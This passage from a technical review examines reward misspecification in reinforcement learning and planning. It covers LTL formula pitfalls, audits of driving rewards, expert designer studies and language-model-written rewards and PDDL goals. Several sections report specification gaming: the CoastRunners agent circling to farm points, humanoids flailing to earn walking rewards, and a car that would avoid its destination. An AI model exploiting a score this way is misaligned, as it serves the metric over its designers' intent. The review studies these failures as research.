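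Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It computes how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by each policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, then uses a linear program to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They ran it on 200 random tasks per setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The tasks were random sets of policies, not tasks that anyone wanted done, so these runs do not show how often designers meet the problem.

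Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know which environment the robot will be in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward. This supports Littman and colleagues' complaint about changing environments.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for rewards averaged over an endless run. A car can stay where it is or make a trip to a petrol station and back, and it should visit the station exactly once. A run with one visit has the same long-run average as a run with none, because in both the car eventually stays put forever. Any memoryless reward that makes the correct behaviour optimal therefore makes never visiting optimal too. The proof holds even if the planner knows every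 transition probability. A reward machine that tracks whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

### Formulas that misfire

Thiébaux and colleagues write rewards as formulas by adding a symbol, $, which means "the agent is rewarded now". The corridor's original bonus is G(checkpoint → $), which rewards every arrival at the checkpoint. With their weak "until", U, the formula ¬checkpoint U (checkpoint ∧ $) rewards only the first arrival.

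The language also allows formulas that no planner can follow. For example, "If the robot is at the door at the next step, give a reward now" makes a reward depend on the future. The paper's planner builds runs one step at a time and gives as little reward as the formula allows, so it gives none. If the robot then reaches the door, the formula becomes false, and the program stops with an error and shows the user the run that caused it. The designer can avoid this by delaying the reward until the robot is at the door.

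Another faulty formula requires a reward either whenever p is true or whenever p is false, without specifying which. Thiébaux and colleagues know of no simple test that catches all such formulas, but they report that in routine cases it is enough to avoid rewards that depend on the future.

A planner gives no warning when a formula is true for the wrong reason. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) discusses the standard example, G(request → F grant), which holds on any run without a request. Computer scientists call this *vacuous satisfaction*.

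A planner's only optimal policy can be one that satisfies a formula vacuously. Suppose the formula is "whenever the robot collects a parcel, it eventually delivers it", and each delivery succeeds with probability 0.99. Never collecting a parcel satisfies the formula with probability 1, so the planner leaves all the parcels where they are. This is a form of early stopping, even though the designer assigned no numerical rewards.

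Adding "eventually collect a parcel" makes the robot collect one. Requiring it to collect parcels again and again is too strict, because the chance of delivering all of infinitely many parcels is 0. Every policy then has the same score, so the planner can't use the formula to choose between them.

A formula can also leave out something the designer took for granted. In one of Littman and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent has to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, then go to a green cell. Blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent goes round the wall to reach red, then straight through it to green, because the formula forbids blue only until the agent reaches red. Littman and colleagues intended this, but a designer who wanted the agent to avoid blue throughout would have to write "always" instead of "until".

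Some researchers interpret formulas over runs of a fixed length, which changes what the formulas mean. Alur and colleagues point out that "again and again p" and "eventually always p" then both require only that p is true at the last step. A robot that should keep returning to its charger could satisfy the formula by being there only at the last step.

Formulas and reward machines both depend on a *labelling function*, which specifies the propositions that are true in each state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a robot has to guess the labels. A mining robot should dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, it estimates a 0.6 chance of gold. If it treats any cell with a chance above 0.5 as gold, digging there moves its copy of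 the machine to "has gold", and every later estimate of the machine's state starts from that error.

Tracking probabilities does not fix this by itself. Suppose the robot believes there is a 30% chance that a cell contains gold, and treats each dig there as an independent chance of finding it. After ten digs in the same cell, it computes a 97% chance that it has gold, even though the cell either contains gold or doesn't. Li and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the reward machine's state directly from the whole history.

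### Small errors in the model

LTL is much more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities than discounted rewards are. Suppose a formula requires a robot to always stay in a good state. One action never leaves that state, and another leaves it with a chance of one in a million per step. Over an endless run, the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. If someone rounds one in a million down to zero in the model, both actions get probability 1, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. With a reward of 1 per step in the good state and γ = 0.99, the two actions are worth 100 and 99.99, so the same rounding error would hardly matter.

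This sensitivity is a serious obstacle for learners. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the goal. On each attempt, the correct action reaches the goal with a small probability p, and the other action leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Always choosing the correct action succeeds with probability 1, but after N attempts, the chance that the learner has seen either action do anything is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 1% after 10,000 attempts. A learner that doesn't know p can never be sure that it has tried often enough.

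Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy after finitely many attempts only for formulas that can be decided within some fixed number of steps, which excludes "eventually" and "always". The result also applies to planners that can only sample from a simulator, but not to planners that are given the exact transition probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a weaker guarantee. The algorithm works in stages, and with probability 1, every policy it returns from some stage onwards is exactly optimal. Stage k assumes that the smallest non-zero transition probability is 1/2ᵏ and takes enough samples to keep both the error and the chance of failure below 1/2ᵏ if the assumed value is low enough. Eventually the assumed value is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the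 gap between the best policy and the next best, so any later stage that succeeds returns an optimal policy. The failure chances add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. The stage after which every policy is optimal depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

### Turning formulas back into rewards

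Many programs maximise discounted rewards, so researchers often translate a temporal logic formula into a reward machine and discount its rewards. This can change the optimal policy.

Suppose the formula is "eventually door", and the machine gives a reward of 1 at the door. One route reaches the door immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end. On the other, the robot keeps trying a stiff lock that opens with probability 0.001 on each attempt, so it is certain to get through eventually. At γ = 0.99, the first route has an expected return of 0.5 and the second 0.09, so the planner chooses the less reliable route. At γ = 0.9999, the second route's expected return rises to 0.91 and the planner chooses it. But if the lock opens only once in a million attempts on average, that return falls to about 0.01 at the same γ, and the planner chooses the first route again.

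In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that for any discounted reward machine meant to express "eventually door", there are transition probabilities under which a policy that maximizes expected reward is less likely to reach the door than some other policy. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so more memory does not help.

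The theorem is about translations chosen without knowing the transition probabilities. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, designed rewards and discount factors for LTL. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that for any finite MDP, some discount factor and some bound on the rewards make the policies that are optimal for the reward also optimal for the LTL formula. But *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) argues that such schemes are correct only in a limit of their parameters that a learner cannot reach. Unlike a learner, a planner has the model, so it can compute the probability that its policy satisfies the formula. It can also skip the translation and work directly on the product MDP.

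Averaging the rewards over an endless run gives a more faithful translation. In the 2021 paper, Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 per step once the robot has reached the door and 0 before, so the expected average equals the probability of getting there. They also show that averaging fails for "again and again b" if the machine's only input is whether b is true. Visiting b once every million steps satisfies the formula just as well as staying there, but earns a far lower average from a machine that rewards visits to b. A risky plan with frequent visits can then score higher than a plan that is certain to satisfy the formula but visits b rarely.

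They left open whether a machine that also sees the robot's states could do better, and Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that it can. When the machine's designer knows which transitions are possible, the construction identifies cycles that satisfy the formula, with one action for each state, and gives a reward of 1 per step only to runs that eventually settle into one of them. A second construction works without that knowledge. The translation preserves the optimal policies for every LTL formula, but a finite delay does not change the average reward, so the robot may still wander for a thousand steps before settling into a cycle.

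Translating a temporal logic formula into a reward is simple when the task has a fixed length. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a reward at the end of the run that depends on whether the run satisfied the formula. If that reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected value is the probability of success. When all runs have the same length, discounting multiplies every run's reward by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of policies. If runs can end early, the factors differ, and the planner may again favor a policy that finishes sooner but is less likely to succeed.

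### Logics with discounting built in

Littman and colleagues put the discounting into the formula instead. In their *geometric LTL*, each temporal operator applies only for a window of random length, and μ is the chance that the window stays open for another step. (The 2017 paper's worked example uses μ this way, but its tables use μ for the chance that the window closes.) "Always stay in the good state" then means staying there until the window closes. With μ = 0.9, a robot that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving at each step scores about 0.99, rather than 0 as under standard LTL, so small errors in the model no longer matter much.

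The formula ¬b U g still selects a₂ at every slip probability below 1, because a₁ violates it immediately. But the windows also favour shorter routes. In the staircase example, at μ = 0.99, the safe 30-step route scores 0.75 on "eventually door" and the risky two-step shortcut scores 0.89. The planner chooses the safe route only if μ is above about 0.996. The designer again has to set a number, μ, and its right value depends on the length of the corridors.

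In their 2023 paper, Alur and colleagues argue that geometric LTL has no clear meaning when operators are nested, as in "eventually red, and then eventually green". They instead study *discounted LTL*, which gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With discount factor λ, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and "always q" scores 1 − λⁿ if q first fails at step n. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their individual scores.

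These scores can produce odd compromises. Suppose a robot should reach the door and always stay on dry floor, but the only way to the door is through a puddle. Every policy fails under ordinary LTL. Under discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, waiting raises the score for staying dry and lowers the score for arriving. The two scores are equal after about 69 steps, so the optimal policy is to wait that long and then drive through the puddle.

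Alur and colleagues prove that if every operator has the same discount factor, some reward machine reproduces the scores exactly, so a planner with a model can compute an optimal policy. If the factors differ, an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Near-optimal policies can still be learned, but whether a planner can always compute an optimal policy from a known model was an open problem in 2023.

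## Inspections of reward functions written by researchers and by language models

Reading the reward functions that designers have used can show which mistakes they make in practice. Knox and colleagues audited reward functions for autonomous driving. They gathered every reinforcement learning paper on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, then added some from specialist driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose 10 to study closely. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details.

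### Eight checks on driving rewards

The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | clear in 13 of 19 papers, arguable in 2 more |
| 2. Preference order | a higher return for a drive that everyone considers worse | 7 of 9 testable functions |
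| 3. Risk tolerance | more risk than people would accept | 9 of 9 testable functions |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | trained agents that keep misbehaving because it pays | no blatant case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | no count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | two terms that measure the same outcome | no count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | changes to the reward until the agent behaves well | all 8 teams that described their process |
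| 8. Incomplete description | missing details of the task in the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping bonuses and penalties encouraged drivers to keep to the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or stay in the same lane. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues closely studied 10 papers, including eight of the 13 with clear shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and none discussed potential-based shaping or any other form with a safety guarantee. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

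### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the 10 reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

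In one of these papers, a car has to get through a roundabout. At the best speed, 5 metres per second, it earns 5 every tenth of a second, minus a time penalty of 0.1. A collision subtracts 10, which the car earns back in about a fifth of a second. On a route of 125 metres, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 601.5 for crashing halfway and −50 for standing still until the time limit of 50 seconds. Their estimates leave out discounting, but with the roundabout paper's discount factor of 0.99 per decision, crashing still returns more than 500 and standing still about −29.

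With this reward function, completing the route returns 1,225, more than crashing does, so an exact planner takes a safe route if one exists. The wrong ranking matters when every route carries some risk, because the planner would then set off even if it were certain to crash halfway.

### How much risk a reward function accepts

The other two functions rank the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues tested them by looking for the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

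One of the two functions is for a car turning at a junction. It gives −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that the car can wait for at most 20 seconds, or 100 steps. The three returns are

crossing = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

crashing halfway = −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

waiting = −1

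If the car gets across with probability p, driving is exactly as good as waiting when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A planner choosing between these two options would therefore set off whenever the chance of a crash was below 16.5%. At that point the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes once every 0.11 km.

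The stricter of the two functions reaches its indifference point at about 1 km per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, so none of the nine functions requires a car to drive more safely than such a driver.

With a collision penalty of P, the indifference point is (P − 0.9)/1.8 safe crossings per crash. To match the drunk teenager's standard of about 2,000 km per collision, or 100,000 crossings, the junction penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

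The time limit also affects how much risk the planner accepts. The same paper allows 60 seconds at junctions where something blocks the driver's view. The penalty for waiting is then 3 instead of 1, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the planner sets off whenever the chance of a crash is below 35%. Because the penalty for waiting is larger, the planner accepts twice the risk at the junctions where it can see less, just as a penalty on each step can send a robot into a pit.

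A possible defence of small collision penalties is that a large one may lead a learner that still drives badly to stop moving and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves. The defence doesn't apply to an exact planner, which already has the model and needs no practice.

Rewarding outcomes instead of driving habits does not remove the difficulty. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. A taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway would then score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, since some of the prices already exist. For instance, the US Department of Transportation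 valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

### Loops in driving and in games

Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the behaviour of the trained driving agents. They suspect that trial and error had removed any such loopholes. All eight teams that described their process had written the reward function as a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. They would probably have noticed an obvious fault, such as a car driving in circles, while making these adjustments.

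Trial and error removes only the flaws that a particular learner finds during a particular training run. One of the 10 reward functions rewards speed every tenth of a second but gives no reward for arriving, which ends the run. Knox and colleagues estimate that a 1 km trip at 60 km/h earns a total reward of 36,000. Driving at that speed for the full six minutes allowed, without arriving, would earn 216,000, minus any penalties for cornering too fast or ignoring instructions to turn. Unless those penalties are large, an exact planner would avoid the destination.

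The best-known loop comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress in the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It also scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, so the agent had not merely failed to find the finish, and a planner that maximised the same score would not race normally either.

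*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward for hitting targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. The reward did have that effect, but OpenAI's researchers hadn't added it to guide the boat. They had used the game's own score and assumed that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

CoastRunners is one of about 60 cases that Krakovna and colleagues had collected from existing lists and from contributors. The collection shows that a type of failure can happen, but not how often. Nobody records how many reward functions worked as intended, and contributors probably notice conspicuous failures, such as a burning boat, sooner than subtle ones, such as a slightly reckless driver.

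The cases also have different causes. In one, a bug in the simulator let a robot that was supposed to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. For a planner, that bug would be an error in the model. In another, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over. The designers had rewarded an outcome, as the textbooks advise, but had left out part of it. A declared goal with the same omission would produce the same behaviour.

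*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested flawed rewards more systematically in 2022, using nine in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an aeroplane game. In five cases, larger neural networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. One flawed reward measured the average speed of traffic instead of the average commuting time. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because the cars already on the motorway then didn't have to slow down.

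Whether a flaw lowers the true reward seems to depend on the kind of flaw. Giving a correct term the wrong weight lowered the true reward in one case out of four, while measuring the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of commuting time, lowered it in three out of four. The samples are small, and the researchers built the flaws on purpose, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often designers make such mistakes.

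### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do some of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a model writes reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. BIRD implements 14 published methods and compares six of them on simulated robots. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. In most methods it wrote eight in each of five rounds, without seeing the *reference reward* that each environment's creators had supplied.

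The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as including advice on reward writing in the prompt. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the model
- ranking rewards by how often the trained policy succeeded at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

These gains may depend on how well a learner trains, so they may not carry over to planners. BIRD also compared the rewards directly. For four methods, it measured the distance between the best reward in each round and the reference reward. The measure ignores potential-based shaping, and a distance of 0 means that the two rewards have the same optimal policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, the model's rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 away from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

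The model therefore did much better than chance, but revision did not bring its rewards closer to the reference. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce better policies. Some of the benefit of revision may therefore come from making a reward easier to learn from, which would not help an exact planner.

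In some of the runs, a program also checked whether each new reward gave a higher return to an expert demonstration than to random behaviour. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, which suggests that a useful check has to compare two behaviours that a plausible reward might rank in the wrong order. The result doesn't show that the model writes safer rewards than the driving researchers did, because this test is easier than comparing a crash with a parked car.

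Two of the study's authors then watched clips of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. On the tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoid flailed frantically instead of walking or crawling.

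A learning algorithm might have found these movements by accident, so the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reference reward. The fault is therefore in the reference rewards, which human researchers wrote. The walking reward combines terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, none of which requires a robot to take steps. The scripted policies show that a planner could score highly without walking, though they do not show that hopping is optimal.

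The evidence on subtler faults is weak because there were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. There was much less room for disagreement about the humanoid, which got the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. The researchers also chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 can't be used to estimate how often such policies occur.

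Some failures are hard to see on video. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Methods that replace the benchmark score with a model's judgement of video frames may miss such failures. The model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark on the highest-scoring policies, where the average gap was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

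### Goals written by language models

A language model can also write a goal for a planner. Classical planners, which assume that every action has a predictable result, usually take input written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A problem file *parses* if it follows the rules of the language, and it is *solvable* if a planner can find a plan for it. Both properties can be tested automatically, but a file that passes both tests can still fail to describe the task the user asked for.

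*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured this third property directly. Its program adds all the facts that a goal implies, then checks whether the generated problem matches the correct one apart from the names of objects. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The test covers the whole file, so a file could fail even if the model had understood the goal. Many of the errors came from assigning types to objects in domains that have no types.

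*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still cites Planetarium's correctness figures of 24.8% to 34.2%, which are for models from 2024. Newer figures are lacking partly because correctness is hard to test. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three classical domains, and for a new domain there is no correct file to compare with.

Planners catch some errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery problem that leaves out a road between two places. The file parses, but no truck can make the trip, so the planner reports a failure and the language model can add the road. With a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, 76.3% of files parsed, and a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. But a planner doesn't catch the error if the file names the wrong destination, because it still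 finds a plan and reports success.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tried to catch such errors with a second language model. Their system accepts a file only if it parses, fits the domain, has a valid plan and passes a check by the second model, which compares it with the user's description. Otherwise, the first model gets the criticism and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The system still accepted many files that did not match the correct ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, but with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 too, acceptance was often high while agreement with the correct file varied more, especially for problems with durations or numerical quantities.

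The gap probably overstates the number of misunderstood tasks. Outside the three domains that Planetarium covers, Rosa and colleagues could only check whether two files list the same facts after renaming the objects, so a file that describes the same task differently counts as a mismatch. The comparison does catch a file that maximises a quantity the user wanted to minimise, which an ordinary planner would solve without reporting an error.

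Results are much better when the model writes only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games, more than half of them written by people with no experience of PDDL. The domain could express 45 of the goals, and for the other 45 the correct answer was to say that it could not. An expert checked the meaning of any translation that didn't exactly match a reference answer. Six models from 2025 got between 92% and 96% of the goals right and made only one syntax error in total. By subtraction, each model produced a well-formed translation with the wrong meaning for at most two of the expressible goals.

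A more common error was translating a goal that the domain could not express, which each model did for two to four of the 45. One such goal in the test was to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes, in a domain with no way to state the deadline. If a model left the deadline out, the planner would find a valid plan for a different task, and the user would see no warning in the output.

With an earlier version of the prompt, the models often invented goals for requests that the domain could not express. Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by listing reasons why a translation might be impossible and telling the models to explain when one applied.

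Even a translation that counts as correct can leave part of the request out of the goal. Balyo and colleagues class "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, but a PDDL goal can state only that 40,000 resources must be collected. The planner will look for a fast plan only if someone has also set it to minimise time.

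## Experiments with expert reward designers

Anyone inspecting published reward functions has to infer what each designer wanted. Booth and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 30 people the same small task, with a stated aim and only four rewards to choose. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one version of the task.

### Thirty designers and four numbers

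The task is Hungry Thirsty, the grid world from the opening section. The agent should stay fed but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps the agent fed for only one step. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. A run lasts 200 steps.

The designer chooses a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues list the four rewards in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The rewards [0, 0, 1, 1] express the aim exactly, because they are positive only when the agent is fed.

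The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it. In a one-hour session, each participant chose rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents while thinking aloud, and submitted the best combination. They earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

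The researchers computed the optimal policy for each reward with value iteration, using the participant's discount factor, so poor learning can't explain a failure. They called a reward valid for a layout if, over 100 test runs, its optimal policy kept the agent fed for as long as the optimal policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did.

| Grid | Nearest food and water | Valid there | Farthest food and water | Valid there |
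|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 5 steps apart | 10 of 12 | 16 steps apart | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 steps apart | 15 of 18 | 9 steps apart | 10 of 18 |
| Both | | 25 of 30 (83%) | | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The first 12 participants used the larger grid. The researchers then switched to the smaller one because people were struggling.

Eleven participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart. The researchers wanted a single reward that worked in every layout, but the program picked a new layout at random for each training run. Only four of the 12 layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. Some of the failures may therefore come from too little testing. With a planner, a designer could have computed the optimal policy for all 12 layouts.

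### Why distance changes the optimal policy

One participant submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], the reward from the opening section that makes it optimal to drink forever. Another submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but makes the agent stay at the water when the two are in opposite corners.

A rough calculation shows why. Assume that an agent that drinks at every step never becomes thirsty. Under the second reward, it then earns 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. The alternative is to walk n steps to the food, eat until thirsty, walk back and drink. With a 10% chance of thirst per step, the agent eats ten times on average, and the last of those steps leaves it thirsty. If it reaches the food before becoming thirsty, the round trip takes 2n + 11 steps on average and earns

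0.5(n + 1) + 9 × 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.05n

The terms are for walking out and drinking, for nine steps of eating, for the last step of eating, and for walking back thirsty. With n = 3, the total is 11.35 over 17 steps, or 0.67 per step. With n = 9, it is 14.05 over 29 steps, or 0.48 per step, which is already less than the agent gets by drinking.

The agent may also become thirsty on the way and have to turn back. Its chance of reaching the food first is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three steps and 39% for nine. Including the failed trips gives these averages per step:

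| Rewards | Drinking forever | Fetching food 3 steps away | Fetching food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

For the first reward, drinking is clearly better at nine steps, but at three steps the two policies are too close for such a rough calculation to rank them. For the second reward, the best policy changes between five and six steps.

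The second participant could have fixed the nine-step case by lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.5 to about 0.3. For the 16-step case on the larger grid, the reward would have to be about 0.12. The right value depends on the layout, as it does for the checkpoint bonus and the pit penalty.

Making that reward negative is not enough, because every run lasts 200 steps and adding a constant to all four rewards doesn't change which behavior is best. Only the differences between the rewards matter. A third participant submitted [−1.0, −0.05, −0.25, 1.0], which gives no positive reward for any hungry state. By the same calculation, drinking forever earns −0.05 per step and fetching food nine steps away earns −0.21, so the agent still stays at the water. If thirst doesn't affect a hungry agent's reward, as in [0, 0, 1, 1], drinking has no value of its own and the problem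 disappears at every distance.

### Scoring moments instead of runs

The researchers coded everything the participants said, looked for recurring themes, and found that 83% of the participants had chosen rewards by ranking how good each state was. For example, the participant who wrote the first reward reasoned that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger.

Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them, who designed the second reward, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water" than look for food. This participant still submitted such a reward, so knowing about the danger was not enough to avoid it. Without a calculation, it is hard to see that a reward of 0.5 is safe at five steps but unsafe at six.

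Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. In both worked examples, the extra reward for not being thirsty causes the failure.

Booth and colleagues note a similar finding by Knox and Stone in 2015. Non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback also paid little attention to how rewards accumulate. The habit may therefore not depend on training in reinforcement learning, though the two studies gave people different tasks.

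### Rewards that suit only one learner

Participants worked by trial and error. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and half of them named a specific error before making a change. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 22 had also used trial and error for their most recent reward function, and seven had removed a loophole after seeing an agent exploit it.

This process can lead to *overfitting*, which means choosing a reward function that works well with one learning algorithm or group of settings but badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested 107 of the participants' reward functions, all valid in easy layouts, with four learning algorithms. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], one algorithm's agent was fed for about 232,000 steps in total over 5,000 training runs, while another's was fed for 107 steps. For most pairs of algorithms, the two rankings of the reward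 functions were nearly unrelated.

The participants' own choices also showed overfitting. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. That test is fairly easy to fail, because a gap with one algorithm is enough. Judged by average performance across the three algorithms, 46% had overfitted.

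Overfitting a reward function to a learning algorithm matters less for exact planners, which don't learn. The risk comes from reusing a learning experiment's reward function in a planner, because its values may include adjustments that helped only the original learner. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward function to define the task and another to help the algorithm learn, and an exact planner needs only the first.

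### How far the results extend

The 47% figure comes from one task, and most of the participants were students. Participants had an hour and saw the behaviour of partly trained agents instead of optimal plans. A planner's user would get clearer feedback, so the error rate might be lower. But most real tasks need more than four numbers to specify the reward, which might raise it.

The study also had no comparison group. Booth and colleagues suggest that reward machines might help people write correct rewards, but nobody in the experiment used a reward machine, a declared goal or a logical formula. The results show that experts often misspecify per-step rewards, but not that they would have done better with another way of specifying the task.

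### Checking a reward against a ranking of runs

In the survey, 18 of the 24 practitioners had evaluated their rewards by watching a trained agent. Only two had scored example runs, as Knox and colleagues did to compare a crash with a parked car.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of check into a number, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some runs from best to worst, and the reward function ranks the same runs by their returns. If the two rankings agree on P pairs of runs and disagree on Q pairs, and neither contains ties, the coefficient is

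(P − Q)/(P + Q)

It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings. A longer version of the formula handles ties.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips and otherwise arrives safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The person's ranking of these four options agrees with the reward function's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

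The calculation uses a person's judgements and doesn't need a correct reward function for comparison. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the result. Adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change it either, provided that the runs never end and all start from the same state or distribution of states.

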